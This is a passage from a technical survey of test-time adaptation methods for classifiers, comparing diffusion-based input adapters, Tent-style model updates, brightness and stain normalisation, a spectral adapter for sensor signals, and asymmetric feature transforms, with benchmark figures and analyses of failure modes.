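With the averaged prediction, DDA was the best of these methods on all five classifiers. DiffPure was worse than no adaptation on every one. In 2022, DDA's results were good evidence that one diffusion model, trained once on source photographs, could work with several classifiers and many corruptions without retuning.

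The column for the adapted image alone shows weaker results. On ResNet-50, the oldest and weakest of the five classifiers, the adapted image accounts for most of the gain. On ConvNeXt-T it is no better than the corrupted original, and on the two largest classifiers it is worse, by 1.9 and 2.8 points. DDA improves on the original for these three classifiers only when it combines the predictions from both images.

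Averaging the predictions for the original and adapted images added 4.9 points on ConvNeXt-T, even though the two were equally accurate, because they are wrong on different images. The adapted image is better for speckle and the original is better for fog, and the more confident prediction tends to be correct. Choosing the more confident prediction worked almost as well as averaging, at 43.9% on ConvNeXt-T. Blending the two images before classification worked less well, at 42.8%.

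### Which corruptions DDA removes

The results behind these averages differ greatly between corruptions. *SteeringTTA* (Yu, Oh and colleagues, 2025) reran DDA with ResNet-50 on a smaller sample of 500 images per corruption and reported the result for each corruption. These figures use the averaged prediction.

| Corruption | No adaptation | DDA |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 5.2% | 50.4% |
| Shot noise | 8.2% | 51.4% |
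| Impulse noise | 6.0% | 49.6% |
| Elastic warping | 14.6% | 34.2% |
| Pixelation | 30.4% | 47.8% |
| Frost | 20.8% | 27.6% |
| Defocus blur | 12.0% | 12.4% |
| Motion blur | 12.8% | 13.0% |
| Contrast loss | 3.0% | 2.8% |
| Fog | 21.4% | 18.6% |

The three kinds of noise account for about 70% of DDA's total improvement over all 15 corruptions, and warping and pixelation account for most of the rest. This is unsurprising, since the diffusion model was trained to remove noise. Accuracy barely changes on defocus and motion blur. On fog, it falls by 2.8 points, or 14 images out of 500, even with the averaging.

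Gao and colleagues also found that the adapted image alone performed worst on fog and contrast. They suggest that the training data, as well as the guidance, contributes to this. ImageNet contains ordinary photographs of misty and dimly lit scenes, so a foggy image may already resemble the images the diffusion model was trained on, in which case denoising would tend not to change it.

Guidance can also strengthen a corruption. Yu and colleagues show a frost-corrupted photograph of a fire salamander that ResNet-50 misclassified as a garden spider, with the correct class among its top five predictions. After DDA, the frost pattern was stronger, the top prediction was a spider's web, and the salamander had dropped out of the top 25. DDA still raised average accuracy on frost-corrupted images.

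*Turn Down the Noise* (Raman, Kannan and colleagues, 2023) used a second classifier, as Ben-David and colleagues did, to measure how close diffused images come to source images. It compared clean CIFAR-10 images with corrupted ones, before and after a variant of DDA adapted the corrupted images. On a scale from 0 to 2, adaptation reduced the distance for Gaussian noise from 1.17 to 0.42, but the distance rose slightly for fog (0.99 to 1.00) and contrast (1.29 to 1.31). The average over 15 corruptions fell from 1.07 to 0.86.

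Their figures also show that this distance is a poor predictor of classifier error. Brightened images were the furthest from clean ones, at 1.65, yet the unadapted classifier had its lowest error rate on them, 9.3%. JPEG-compressed images were the closest, at 0.58, but its error rate on them was 30.3%.

DDA did less well on ImageNet-C-bar, a set of 10 corruptions chosen to differ from those in ImageNet-C. ResNet-50 improved from 25.8% to 29.4%, but Swin-T fell from 44.2% to 43.8% and ConvNeXt-T from 47.2% to 46.3%. Success on the original 15 corruptions is therefore limited evidence of success on new ones, at least with a strong classifier. On ImageNet-W, where every photograph carries a watermark that misleads classifiers, DDA raised ResNet-50 from 47.4% to 58.3%.

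### Ablations and settings

Gao and colleagues removed parts of DDA one at a time, and varied D and w, to find out which parts matter. The table gives ResNet-50's accuracy on the adapted image alone. The normal setting is D = 4 and w = 6.

| Version | Shot noise | Elastic warping | Glass blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise and denoise, without guidance | 19.5% | 24.5% | 13.9% |
| Start from pure noise, with guidance | 20.7% | 17.7% | 7.6% |
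| Full DDA | 48.7% | 32.3% | 12.0% |
| Full DDA, coarser filter (D = 8) | 40.4% | 41.6% | 19.7% |
| Full DDA, weaker pull (w = 3) | 48.2% | 38.0% | 17.9% |

On shot noise, starting from the noised test image and also guiding the denoising gives more than twice the accuracy of doing either alone. On glass blur, the guidance slightly lowers ResNet-50's accuracy, probably because it keeps reintroducing the blur.

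The best settings depend on the corruption. A coarser filter gains 9.3 points on warping but loses 8.3 on shot noise. A weaker pull would have lost half a point on shot noise and gained almost six on each of the other two corruptions, so the normal setting is not the best compromise for these three. An owner who knew the corruption could choose better values, but finding them would require labelled examples of it or a good simulation.

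### The cost of denoising each image

On a GeForce RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, DDA took 13.5 seconds per image, compared with 0.7 seconds for MEMO and 31.7 for DiffPure. DEIS, a faster sampling method that takes fewer, larger denoising steps, cut DDA's time to 2.4 seconds but lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 29.7% to 27.0%.

DDA also needs as much computation for later images as for the first, because it starts afresh on every image. A model adaptation method can learn from the first thousand foggy images and apply the result to the next thousand.

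### Updating the model instead

Because of that independence, the rest of the test data doesn't affect DDA's accuracy. It can affect Tent's, because Tent adjusts some of the classifier's parameters on each batch to make its predictions more confident, and keeps the changes for later batches. Gao and colleagues varied the batch size, whether images arrived in random order or one class after another, and whether a batch mixed several corruptions. The table gives accuracy in percent at severity 5.

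| Method and target data | ResNet-50 | Swin-T | ConvNeXt-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.7 | 33.1 | 39.3 |
| DDA, any order or batch size | 29.7 | 40.0 | 44.2 |
| Tent, one corruption, random order, batches of 64 | 37.8 | 50.6 | 54.3 |
| Tent, one corruption, random order, single images | 11.4 | 25.6 | 35.6 |
| Tent, one corruption, class by class, batches of 64 | 10.4 | 7.6 | 30.5 |
| Tent, all corruptions mixed, random order, batches of 64 | 6.5 | 36.9 | 47.4 |

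When images with a single type of corruption arrive in random order and in batches of 64, Tent beats DDA by 8 to 11 points on these classifiers. On ConvNeXt-B, Tent scored 59.1% and DDA scored 49.4%. Tent also beats DDA on ConvNeXt-T when the batches mix all 15 corruptions. But on single images, or when the classes arrive one after another, Tent makes all three classifiers in the table worse than no adaptation does.

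Real data often arrive in these difficult ways. A camera on a production line may see the same product for an hour, and a clinic may need an answer for one patient at a time. An owner who can wait for a mixed batch has good reason to prefer Tent, but DDA is safer when images must be classified one at a time.

The comparison is not entirely fair to Tent, because Gao and colleagues ran a modified version that also rewards varied predictions across a batch and, in classifiers without batch normalisation, updates nearly all the weights. When a batch holds only one class, rewarding varied predictions pushes the classifier towards wrong answers. With a single image, the two parts of the objective cancel exactly in the formula as written, so there is nothing to learn from. The failures on small and ordered batches are therefore evidence about this version, and the original might fail less badly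 or in other ways. Gao and colleagues also found Tent very sensitive to its learning rate, which an owner without target labels has no direct way to tune.

### Guidance from the classifier

DDA's guidance does not depend on how the classifier responds to the image. *GDA* (Tsai, Chen and colleagues, 2024) replaces the low-pass filter with three objectives and adjusts the image at each denoising step to improve all three.

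The first objective is marginal entropy. GDA makes 16 altered copies of the current clean estimate, averages the classifier's predictions over them and measures how uncertain the average is. MEMO has the same objective, but GDA reduces it by changing the image instead of the weights. The second objective concerns style. CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, compares the image with a phrase such as "photo-realistic". The third protects content by requiring each patch of the adapted image to resemble the patch in the same position in the original more than it resembles the other patches. At the end, GDA keeps either the original or the adapted image, whichever gives the more certain prediction.

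On ImageNet-C at severity 5, GDA reached 31.8% with ResNet-50 and 44.8% with ConvNeXt-T, compared with 29.7% and 44.2% for DDA. The paper's main ImageNet-C table shows a larger advantage for GDA on most classifiers, but it uses severity 3 and a version of DDA cut to 10 steps.

GDA helps more with changes of style, which DDA's filter was not meant to handle. ImageNet-R contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. ResNet-50 scores 37.0% on it without adaptation, 42.0% with DDA and 44.5% with GDA. Without the entropy objective, GDA scores 39.4%, so the classifier's feedback accounts for most of the gain. The improvement on sketches is smaller, from 23.0% to 25.5%.

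Tsai and colleagues report 3.49 seconds per image for GDA and 13.5 for DDA. The DDA figure matches the one Gao and colleagues published, so the two times may come from different hardware. GDA should still be faster on any machine because it needs 10 steps instead of 50.

Despite these gains, GDA has two drawbacks. It must compute gradients through the classifier, so a customer who can only submit images and receive predictions cannot use it. It also has three weights to set, and Tsai and colleagues used different values for different benchmarks. On ImageNet-R, changing the weight of the style objective alone moved accuracy between 38.6% and 44.5%. Even with well-chosen weights, GDA scored lower than Tent in their test with ResNet-50, reaching 41.7% against 43.9% for Tent, which used batches of 16 and was reset after each one.

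SteeringTTA, by Yu and colleagues, uses the classifier's predictions but not its gradients. It denoises four versions of the image in parallel, with DDA's low-pass guidance, and scores each one during the process. When the scores become uneven, it drops low-scoring versions and duplicates high-scoring ones. The score depends on a shortlist of classes that together received 70% of the classifier's probability on the corrupted image. Early in the process, a version scores well if the classifier still gives high probability to the shortlist as a whole, and later if it concentrates that probability on one of those classes.

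On the small ImageNet-C sample, this raised accuracy from DDA's 31.07% to 31.57%. The gain is 38 images out of 7,500 in a single run, and the method requires denoising four images instead of one. Feeding the same score back as a gradient gave 31.00%, no improvement on DDA.

Yu and colleagues also ran SteeringTTA with the true label as the score, which no real system could do. Accuracy rose only to 33.45%. The gain was 7.3 points on the three kinds of noise but less than 1 point on blur. Even perfect scoring cannot help if none of the four candidate images is good, so better scoring would add little for blur or fog. Progress on those corruptions probably depends on different guidance or a different generative model.

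### Using diffused inputs to update the model

Gao and colleagues expected that combining input and model updates would work better than either alone. Raman and colleagues tested one such combination, D-TAPE, on CIFAR-10-C. D-TAPE keeps two copies of the classifier, a teacher and a student. The teacher predicts a label from the original image and a diffused version of it, and the student learns from that prediction. The teacher's weights then move slowly towards the student's. If the teacher is more confident about the original than about the diffused image, D-TAPE ignores the diffused one.

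The 15 corruptions came one after another at severity 5, in batches of 200 images. The unadapted classifier had an error of 43.5%, DDA 33.0%, and Tent 20.3%. D-TAPE had an error of 14.5%, compared with 16.2% for CoTTA, a similar teacher-student method without diffusion. Its largest gains over CoTTA were on glass blur, where the error fell from 27.9% to 22.7%, and on Gaussian noise, from 24.3% to 19.3%.

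The experiment also shows why the hybrid must be able to discard the diffused image. DDA raised the error on fog from 26.0% to 39.1% and on contrast from 46.7% to 61.2%. When Raman and colleagues made D-TAPE average the two predictions every time, its error on contrast rose from 10.6% to 17.4%. Most of D-TAPE's advantage over DDA comes from updating the model, since CoTTA gets nearly all of that advantage without diffusion.

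Other hybrids use a diffusion model for feedback and do not need to generate a replacement image. *Diffusion-TTA* (2023) gives the task model's output to a diffusion model, which uses it to help predict the noise added to the image. Better output makes the noise easier to predict, so the prediction error can be used to train the task model. The method applies to classifiers and to models that label each pixel or estimate depth. It usually averages over many noise levels, and using a single random level reduced classification accuracy by 2.9 points in one test. *Exploring Structured Semantic Priors Underlying Diffusion Score for Test-time Adaptation* (2025) proposes a method that needs only one well-chosen noise level and performs considerably better than *Diffusion-TTA*.

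*MITA* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses the classifier itself as the generative model instead of a separate diffusion model, treating its raw class scores as a measure of how plausible an image is. It first updates the classifier to increase the measured plausibility of the test images, then nudges each image to increase its plausibility under the updated classifier. All these methods change the classifier, so an owner who has to keep it frozen can't use them.

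### Speed, segmentation and current results

Since 2024, researchers have tried to reduce the computation that diffusion requires and to extend it to tasks beyond classification. *Efficient Diffusion-Driven Corruption Editor for Test-Time Adaptation* proposes working on a compressed representation of the image instead of its pixels. The method fine-tunes an image-editing diffusion model on simulated corruptions. It therefore loses one of DDA's advantages, that its diffusion model needs no knowledge of corruptions in advance, and its results depend on how well the simulations match the real shift. Niu and colleagues also describe TF-Cal, a lighter approach that adjusts the strength of different spatial frequencies to match the source and needs no generative model.

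Dense prediction, in which a model labels every pixel or estimates its depth, is harder for an input adapter. A classifier can still recognise a car after a diffusion model redraws its outline, but a model that marks the car's exact boundary will get the moved pixels wrong. Xiao and Snoek found that most test-time methods for these tasks update the model. They note that changing the input makes fine detail hard to preserve, and that predicting every pixel gives a model more to learn from.

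Tjio (2025) tries to preserve that detail with FOCUS. DDA applies the same filter to the whole image, whereas FOCUS uses a small network to predict which frequencies to preserve at each location. These predictions then guide the diffusion model as it removes the corruption. Tjio applies the method to segmentation and depth estimation under the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions. FDD, an earlier method that Niu and colleagues describe, similarly predicts high-pass and low-pass filters from each input to preserve shape and colour.

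Model updates have not solved dense prediction either. In the segmentation experiments of *TestMate* (2026), Tent, CoTTA and the related method EATA were only marginally better than the unadapted model. DIGA, which adapts without computing gradients, did 4 to 5% better than the other baselines. Tent's large lead over DDA on photographs is therefore weak evidence of how the two would compare on segmentation.

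Diffusion adapters for classification have improved only slightly since 2022. With ResNet-50 at severity 5, DDA scored 29.7% and GDA 31.8%, and SteeringTTA gained half a point over DDA on a smaller sample. Tent scored higher than any of them, with 37.8% on random batches of 64.

In their 2026 survey, Niu and colleagues recommend diffusion adapters for corruptions that the diffusion model can plausibly turn back into source-like images. Even then, the adapted inputs don't fully match real source photographs. *Everything to the Synthetic* (2024) proposes fine-tuning the classifier on diffusion-made images, because the adapted inputs resemble them more closely.

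## Small learned corrections to the input

A diffusion model can redraw any part of an image. An adapter can instead be restricted to one kind of change, such as multiplying every pixel by the same number. A restricted adapter corrects fewer shifts (this multiplication cannot undo a blur, for example), but its users know in advance some of the changes it cannot make to an input.

### A single gain

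Oprescu (2025), in *Unsupervised Few-Shot Sample Test-Time Adaptation via Entropy Minimization*, tested one of the smallest possible families. The adapter, called ITEM, has a single parameter, the gain c:

a(x) = clip(c · x, 0, 1),

where clip cuts off values outside the valid range of brightness. ITEM starts at c = 1, passes a few target images through the frozen classifier and measures the entropy of each prediction, −Σ p_k log p_k, where p_k is the probability of class k. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when every class has the same share. Gradient descent then changes c to lower the average entropy. The gradient passes through the classifier, but only c changes.

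Oprescu trained small networks on ten images per class and dimmed the test images to a fifth of their brightness. On MNIST (handwritten digits), accuracy fell from 83.2% to 67.4%, and ITEM raised it to 83.3% using one target image per class. On Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), accuracy fell from 73.6% to 34.4%, and ITEM raised it to 73.0%. Replacing the network's normalisation statistics worked about as well (83.2% and 73.7%), but that requires access to its internal layers.

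A gain of 5 would exactly reverse the dimming. ITEM learned gains of 3.80 for digits and 6.84 for clothing, and at 6.84 every pixel originally above 73% of full brightness turns white. Accuracy hardly suffered, because a wide range of gains works almost equally well. On digits, any gain between 1.95 and 10 came within 1% of the best accuracy.

Entropy also tends to favour high gains because they can raise confidence without changing the prediction. In a classifier whose scores grow in proportion to its input, for example, tripling the input can raise a confidence of 73% to 95%. ITEM therefore keeps c between 0.1 and 10. Oprescu tested only uniform changes in brightness, the kind of shift that a gain is designed to undo, so the experiments give little evidence about more complex shifts. Because there is only one parameter, an owner who cannot compute gradients could instead try twenty gains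 and compare the entropies.

### Stain normalisation

Colour correction in pathology needs a few more parameters. Most tissue slides carry two dyes, haematoxylin, which colours nuclei blue-purple, and eosin, which colours most of the rest pink. Reinhard normalisation gives each colour channel its own gain and offset:

x′ = (x − μ_t) · σ_r / σ_t + μ_r,

where μ_t and σ_t are the channel's mean and standard deviation in the target image, and μ_r and σ_r are those of a reference image from the source. It works in a colour space whose channels are only weakly correlated.

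Macenko normalisation treats the dyes separately. As Ji and colleagues describe it, the method converts each pixel's intensity I to an optical density, OD = −log₁₀(I/255), because the effects of the two dyes add up on that scale. The densities factor as OD = V · S, where V holds the colours of the dyes and S holds the amount of each dye at each pixel. The method estimates V from the slide, solves for S, rescales S to the reference's range and multiplies it by the reference's V. Vahadane normalisation uses the same kind of factorisation but constrains the amounts of dye to be non-negative. Histogram matching replaces each colour value with the reference value of the same rank, without separating the dyes.

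These four methods recolour pixels in place, so they cannot move the edge of a nucleus, but they can still change which nuclei a model detects. In *SemaNorm*, Chattoraj, Pratiher and colleagues (2026) ran a nucleus detector on colon tissue before and after normalisation. Only 84% of the nuclei matched after Reinhard's method and 88% after Macenko's.

For *Staining normalization in histopathology*, Khan, Härkönen and colleagues (2026) sent sections of the same tissue blocks to 66 laboratories for staining, scanned them all on one scanner and compared eight normalisers. The table gives results for skin. Colour overlap compares the normalised image with the reference, and structural similarity compares it with the image before normalisation. Both have a maximum of 1.

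| Method | Colour overlap | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|
| No normalisation | 0.779 | – |
| Histogram matching | 0.891 | 0.955 |
| CycleGAN (a learned image translator) | 0.871 | 0.940 |
| Reinhard | 0.829 | 0.977 |
| Macenko | 0.822 | 0.937 |
| Vahadane | 0.706 | 0.995 |

Vahadane's method preserved structure best but matched colours worst, even compared with leaving the images unchanged. It removed all the blue-purple of haematoxylin, a loss that the structural score did not reflect. Macenko's method turned some red blood cells blue. Simple formulas can therefore also add misleading content to an image.

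Histogram matching did well partly because every laboratory stained nearly the same tissue. If a new slide contained many more nuclei than the reference, matching the ranks would colour some of the nuclei pink, because the reference has proportionally fewer nuclei. A changed class mix causes the same problem when an adapter matches averages.

### Normalising only the test slides

Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of stain variation and color normalization for prognostic predictions in pathology*, measured how normalisation affects a classifier that has already been trained. Their network predicts from a slide of a lung tumour whether the cancer will spread to the central nervous system. For each of 154 patients they had two slides, cut 10 to 20 micrometres apart from the same tissue block and stained in the same laboratory about eight months apart. The two batches therefore have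 the same patients, labels and class mix, and differ mainly in how the slides were prepared.

A network trained on the first batch had an AUC of 0.81 on new patients from that batch, but only 0.53, close to chance, on the same patients' slides from the second batch. Normalising only the test slides raised the AUC on the second batch to 0.60 with Vahadane's method and 0.61 with CycleGAN, neither significantly better than chance. When the network was trained on the second batch and tested on the first, the AUC was 0.52 without normalisation, 0.58 with Vahadane's method and 0.52 with CycleGAN. Results were similar with Macenko's and Reinhard's methods, and with a large pathology encoder in place of the original network.

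A network trained on the second batch reached 0.74 on new patients from that batch, so lost information cannot explain the failure. Lin and colleagues could still see differences in colour after normalisation, and CycleGAN had made nuclei look darker and more irregular. The task is unusually hard, since pathologists do little better than chance at it. A network trained on about 118 patients may also have relied on details specific to one batch. A more robust classifier might have benefited more from the same correction.

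Other results on normalisation conflict, though they do not isolate the effect of correcting only the test images. Ji and colleagues also tried Macenko normalisation on both training and test slides. The AUC for detecting cancer rose from 0.971 to 0.983 in Stockholm but fell from 0.976 to 0.787 in Stavanger. In *AI-assisted histomorphological stratification of endometrial cancer*, Macenko normalisation lowered the average AUC on an outside hospital's slides from 0.761 to 0.688 with one encoder and from 0.753 to 0.701 with another. In contrast, it raised accuracy from 78.1% to 85.7% on lymph-node images from an unseen hospital in a study by Chattoraj and colleagues, who trained a new classifier on the normalised images. A classifier's owner therefore needs some labelled slides from the new site to know whether a normaliser helps there.

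### A spectral adapter for sensor signals

*Does Source-Free Time-Series Adaptation Really Need Updating the Encoder?* (Meng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SF-FPA, a more flexible adapter for signals such as vibration and acceleration. SF-FPA changes the strength and timing of each frequency in the signal. The classifier consists of an encoder g, which turns the signal into features, and a final layer, which turns the features into class probabilities. The parameters of both stay fixed.

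The adapter handles each sensor channel separately. It first applies a Fourier transform, which writes a signal of T readings as a sum of waves:

S_k = Σ_t x_t · e^(−2πikt/T), for k = 0, 1, …, ⌊T/2⌋.

Wave k completes k cycles over the length of the signal. The amplitude A_k = |S_k| is the wave's strength, and the phase Φ_k, the angle of S_k, is the point in its cycle where the wave starts. A window of 128 accelerometer readings has 65 such waves.

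Two small networks then propose a correction for each component. One reads the amplitudes and outputs numbers m_k, and the other reads the phases and outputs numbers n_k. The corrected values are

Â_k = A_k · (1 + α · tanh(m_k))

Φ̂_k = Φ_k + πβ · tanh(n_k).

Tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, so α and β limit the corrections however large the networks' outputs become. An inverse Fourier transform turns Â and Φ̂ back into a signal of the original length, which goes to the frozen encoder.

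The phase network receives the sine and cosine of each phase instead of the angle itself. Angles of 179° and −179° are only 2° apart on the circle but differ by 358 as plain numbers, so a network given the raw angle could apply very different corrections to two nearly identical signals.

Both networks start with their last layer set to zero. Every m_k and n_k is then zero and a(x) = x, so adaptation begins from the frozen classifier's predictions on the original input rather than on a randomly distorted one. This initialization does not keep the adapter close to the identity as adaptation proceeds.

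### What the bounds prevent

Meng and colleagues used different limits for each of their three benchmarks. WISDM contains phone accelerometer readings of people doing six activities, MFD contains vibrations from healthy and damaged bearings, and Boiler contains readings from three industrial boilers, some of them with a valve fault.

| Benchmark | Amplitude multiplied by | Largest phase change | Components with a phase correction |
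|---|---|---|---|
| WISDM | 0.40 to 1.60 | 103° | 64 of 65 |
| MFD | 0.76 to 1.24 | 33° | 64 of 2,561 |
| Boiler | 0.28 to 1.72 | 85° | 18 of 19 |

The amplitude correction is a multiplication, so a frequency that is absent from the signal stays absent. With α below 1, the multiplier is always positive, so the adapter also cannot erase a frequency or invert its wave. A phase change of 180° would also invert a wave, but keeping β below 1 rules that out. On MFD, the adapter changes the phase of only the lowest 2.5% of frequencies, which protects the timing of sharp, fast events.

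These limits also reduce what the adapter can repair. Meng and colleagues multiplied the WISDM target signals by gains from 0.25 to 3, each combined with a fixed shift in time. The adapter can raise a signal at a quarter of its proper strength to at most 40%, and can lower one at three times its proper strength only to 121%. Yet SF-FPA scored between 68.6% and 69.5% at every gain, while the unadapted classifier ranged from 5.5% to 65.9%. As with ITEM, the classifier recovered even though the adapter did not restore the input exactly.

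The evidence that the phase limit matters is weaker. On WISDM, scores stayed between 69.8% and 70.0% as β varied from 0.5 to 1, and at β = 1 the adapter can reach practically any phase.

Even when the size of a change is bounded, its effect on the prediction can be large. The attacks that DiffPure tries to remove alter each pixel only slightly and still change the prediction. Attackers find them using gradients through the classifier, the same kind used to train ITEM and SF-FPA. ITEM is limited in its ability to make such changes because it applies the same gain to every image. SF-FPA is less limited. Its adapter has 62,595 parameters on WISDM, and its correction depends on the individual signal, so it can strengthen a frequency in one recording and weaken it in the next.

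### Training the adapter without labels

SF-FPA learns its corrections from three quantities, computed on a batch of B unlabelled target signals. Let p_jk be the probability that the classifier gives to class k for the adapted signal j, and let p̄_k be the average of p_jk over the batch. The first two quantities are

L_ent = −(1/B) Σ_j Σ_k p_jk log p_jk

L_div = −Σ_k p̄_k log p̄_k.

L_ent is the average entropy of the individual predictions, and lowering it makes them more confident. L_div is the entropy of the average prediction, and raising it spreads the batch's predictions over many classes. Without L_div, the adapter could minimize the loss by making every signal look like the same class.

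The third quantity uses class prototypes. Before the classifier leaves its developer, someone averages the encoder's features over all source examples of each class and scales the average to length 1, which gives one prototype q_k per class. During adaptation, a signal takes part only if the classifier's highest probability reaches a threshold, 0.90 on WISDM. The predicted class ŷ_j then serves as a pseudo-label, a stand-in for the true label that nobody has. If z_j is the signal's feature vector, also scaled to length 1, then

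L_align = average over the confident signals of (1 − z_j · q_ŷj).

The dot product is 1 when the features point in the same direction as the prototype, so lowering L_align moves confident signals towards the typical source example of their predicted class. The full objective to minimise is

L = λ_ent · L_ent − λ_div · L_div + λ_align · L_align,

with the weights λ set separately for each benchmark. The gradient flows back through the frozen encoder to the adapter's networks, which are the only parts that change.

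### Where to adapt

Meng and colleagues then compared the spectral adapter with adapters that make the correction in other places. In WISDM each person is a separate domain, so the transfer 7→30 applies a classifier trained on person 7 to data from person 30. They ran nine transfers with three random seeds each. Every adapter started from the same source classifiers and minimised the same objective, and they chose the final version of each by its training loss, without target labels. The table gives macro-F1, the average F1 score across the six activities.

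| What changes | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.84% |
| Encoder | 60.69% |
| Spectral adapter and encoder | 62.53% |
| Network acting directly on the readings | 63.47% |
| Spectral adapter | 69.89% |

The most informative result is in the third row, where optimising both the adapter and the encoder scored 7.4 points lower than the spectral adapter, even though leaving the encoder unchanged could have done as well. This is probably because the objective only approximates accuracy, and changing the encoder too gives the optimiser more ways to lower the loss without classifying better. The number of parameters does not explain the result, because the network acting directly on the readings has 62,835, almost the same as the spectral adapter. That network's correction takes a different form and can add waves that were not in the signal.

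The comparison favours the spectral adapter in one respect, because all versions used the loss weights and learning rate that Meng and colleagues had set for SF-FPA. Updating the encoder might work better with its own settings. But in their main WISDM benchmark, the best of seven competing methods, each with its own objective, reached 62.88%, against 69.29% for SF-FPA. They also placed the spectral adapter in front of three of those methods and froze the encoder, which raised each method's average score on each of the three benchmarks. The gains on WISDM were between 3.7 and 10.0 points.

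SF-FPA's advantage on WISDM is an average over people, and its scores varied widely between them. It had the best score on six of the nine transfers. It reached 84.4% on 7→30 but only 37.0% on 22→18, which was still the highest of any method.

On MFD, Meng and colleagues compare the locations on one transfer, from operating condition 0 to condition 2. The unadapted classifier scored 35.79%, updating the encoder gave 60.76%, and the spectral adapter gave 76.25%. The adapter's 15.5-point lead over the encoder update is weak evidence, because SF-FPA had only three runs on this transfer in the main benchmark, with a standard deviation of 20 points. The WISDM result, by contrast, is based on 27 runs per version.

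The amplitude correction matters most to SF-FPA's score on WISDM. Removing only that correction lowered the score from 69.29% to 66.17%, while removing only the phase correction, the prototypes or the confidence threshold lowered it by about one point.

### When the objective rewards mistakes

The sensor that reads 1.5 too high shows how each part of this objective can go wrong. Suppose the frozen classifier also reports a probability and is perfectly calibrated on source data. A typical low-class reading is now 0.5, which the classifier labels high with 98% confidence. An adapter that can add any constant can lower the entropy by increasing every reading further. If it starts by adding zero, the first gradient step on entropy alone goes in this wrong direction. As the constant grows, the classifier labels every object high with confidence approaching 100%, and accuracy approaches 50%.

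A confidence threshold does not remove these errors. About 67% of the low-class objects pass the WISDM threshold of 0.90 with the wrong pseudo-label, so L_align would move their features towards the prototype of the high class. Niu and colleagues call this confirmation bias. They note that entropy objectives rely on the source classifier being reasonably calibrated on the target, and a shift can destroy that calibration.

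How often minimising entropy lowers accuracy depends on the shift. In *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026) ran Tent, which updates the model but minimises the same entropy, on all 75 combinations of corruption and severity in CIFAR-10-C. Accuracy rose by 13.29 points on average but fell in six combinations, mostly mild changes such as slight brightening, where the classifier was already right on at least 90% of images. Recomputing the normalisation statistics without minimising entropy raised average accuracy by 12.17 points and lowered it in seven combinations. Minimising entropy therefore added about one point to the average gain and slightly deepened the losses on the mild corruptions.

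The diversity term corrects the sensor example if the two classes are equally common, because it penalises a batch in which nearly every prediction is high. But it causes errors when the classes are imbalanced. For example, if 90% of the inputs in a batch belong to one of two classes, and λ_ent and λ_div are both 1, correct and fully confident predictions give L_ent − L_div = −0.33. Equally confident predictions that split the batch evenly between the classes give a better score, −0.69, although at least 40% of them are wrong.

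Something like this may have happened on Boiler. When Meng and colleagues adapted from boiler 1 to boiler 2, SF-FPA had a macro-F1 of 39.8%, while two competing methods both scored 49.52% in every run. A classifier that always predicts the majority class would also score 49.52% if that class made up about 98% of the data. At that ratio, more than half of random batches of 32 would contain no examples of the other class. The weight on diversity was 23 times the weight on entropy. A classifier that caught every rare case but split its predictions evenly between the classes would score about 37%, close to SF-FPA's result.

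The diversity term is probably not the whole explanation. By the same calculation, about 93% of boiler 3's data belong to one class, yet SF-FPA with the same weights reached 91.9% on the transfer from boiler 1 and 79.9% on the transfer from boiler 2. An owner who expects a rare class could lower λ_div or replace the uniform target with the expected class mix, but both require knowing roughly what that mix is.

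The objective also fails on a single input. As in the version of Tent that Gao and colleagues ran, the first two terms then cancel if their weights are equal. Otherwise they leave (λ_ent − λ_div) times the prediction's entropy. On MFD and Boiler, λ_div is the larger weight, so the objective would reward the adapter for making the classifier less certain. SF-FPA therefore needs a collection of unlabelled target signals to train the adapter, and Meng and colleagues made 50 passes over theirs on WISDM and 40 on MFD. Training also requires the prototypes. If the developer did not supply them, the owner needs labelled source data to compute them. Once trained, the adapter can process signals one at a time without the prototypes.

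## Changing the test side only, or both sides

Diffusion adapters and SF-FPA change only the target data. Computer vision researchers compared this approach with symmetric adaptation long before anyone used diffusion models as adapters.

### A rotation that a shared transform cannot undo

*What You Saw is Not What You Get* (Kulis, Saenko and Darrell, 2011) uses a drawing of a rotation to argue for changing one side. The argument is easier to follow with numbers. Suppose a program describes each photograph by two features, so each photograph is a point on a plane. In the source domain, mugs lie near (1, 0) and lamps near (0, 1). A new camera rotates every point 90 degrees anticlockwise, so target mugs lie near (0, 1) and target lamps near (−1, 0).

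Target mugs now lie where source lamps lie. A function applied to both domains receives the same two numbers for a target mug and a source lamp, so it must return the same result for both, and no later classifier can separate them. Rotating only the target points back by a quarter-turn puts target mugs with source mugs and target lamps with source lamps. This works because the one-sided transform, unlike the shared one, depends on which camera took the photograph.

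ARC-t, the method that Kulis and colleagues proposed, learns such a transform from labelled examples. It takes the features x of a source image and the features y of a target image and computes a similarity score,

s(x, y) = xᵀWy,

where W is a matrix of numbers to be learned. Multiplying y by W converts the target features into source features, and the score is large when x and the converted features point in the same direction. If x has 800 features and y has 600, W has 800 rows and 600 columns, so the two domains can use different kinds and numbers of features.

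An earlier method by Saenko and colleagues used the same score but required W to be symmetric and positive definite. *Asymmetric and Category Invariant Feature Transformations for Domain Adaptation* (Hoffman, Rodner and colleagues, 2014) points out that such a matrix factors as W = RᵀR, so the score equals (Rx)ᵀ(Ry). The earlier method therefore applied the same transform, R, to both domains.

In the example, the score for a source mug and a target mug is the upper right entry of W, and the score for a source lamp and a target lamp is the negative of the lower left entry. If W is symmetric, those two entries are equal, so at least one matching pair scores zero or less. The asymmetric matrix with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), a clockwise quarter-turn, gives both matching pairs a score of 1 and both mismatched pairs a score of 0.

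ARC-t learns W by comparing labelled source images with labelled target images. It penalises same-class pairs that score below a lower limit and different-class pairs that score above an upper limit. A further penalty on the squared entries of W discourages extreme transforms. The full version makes the transform non-linear by using a kernel, a function that measures how alike two images from the same domain are.

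Kulis and colleagues tested ARC-t on photographs of 31 kinds of office object, taken from an online shop, a digital SLR camera and a webcam. They used nearest-neighbour classifiers, which copy the labels of the most similar labelled images. With three labelled target images per class, ARC-t beat the symmetric method on five of six shifts, but only by 0.8 to 2.4 percentage points, and lost by 2.2 points on the sixth.

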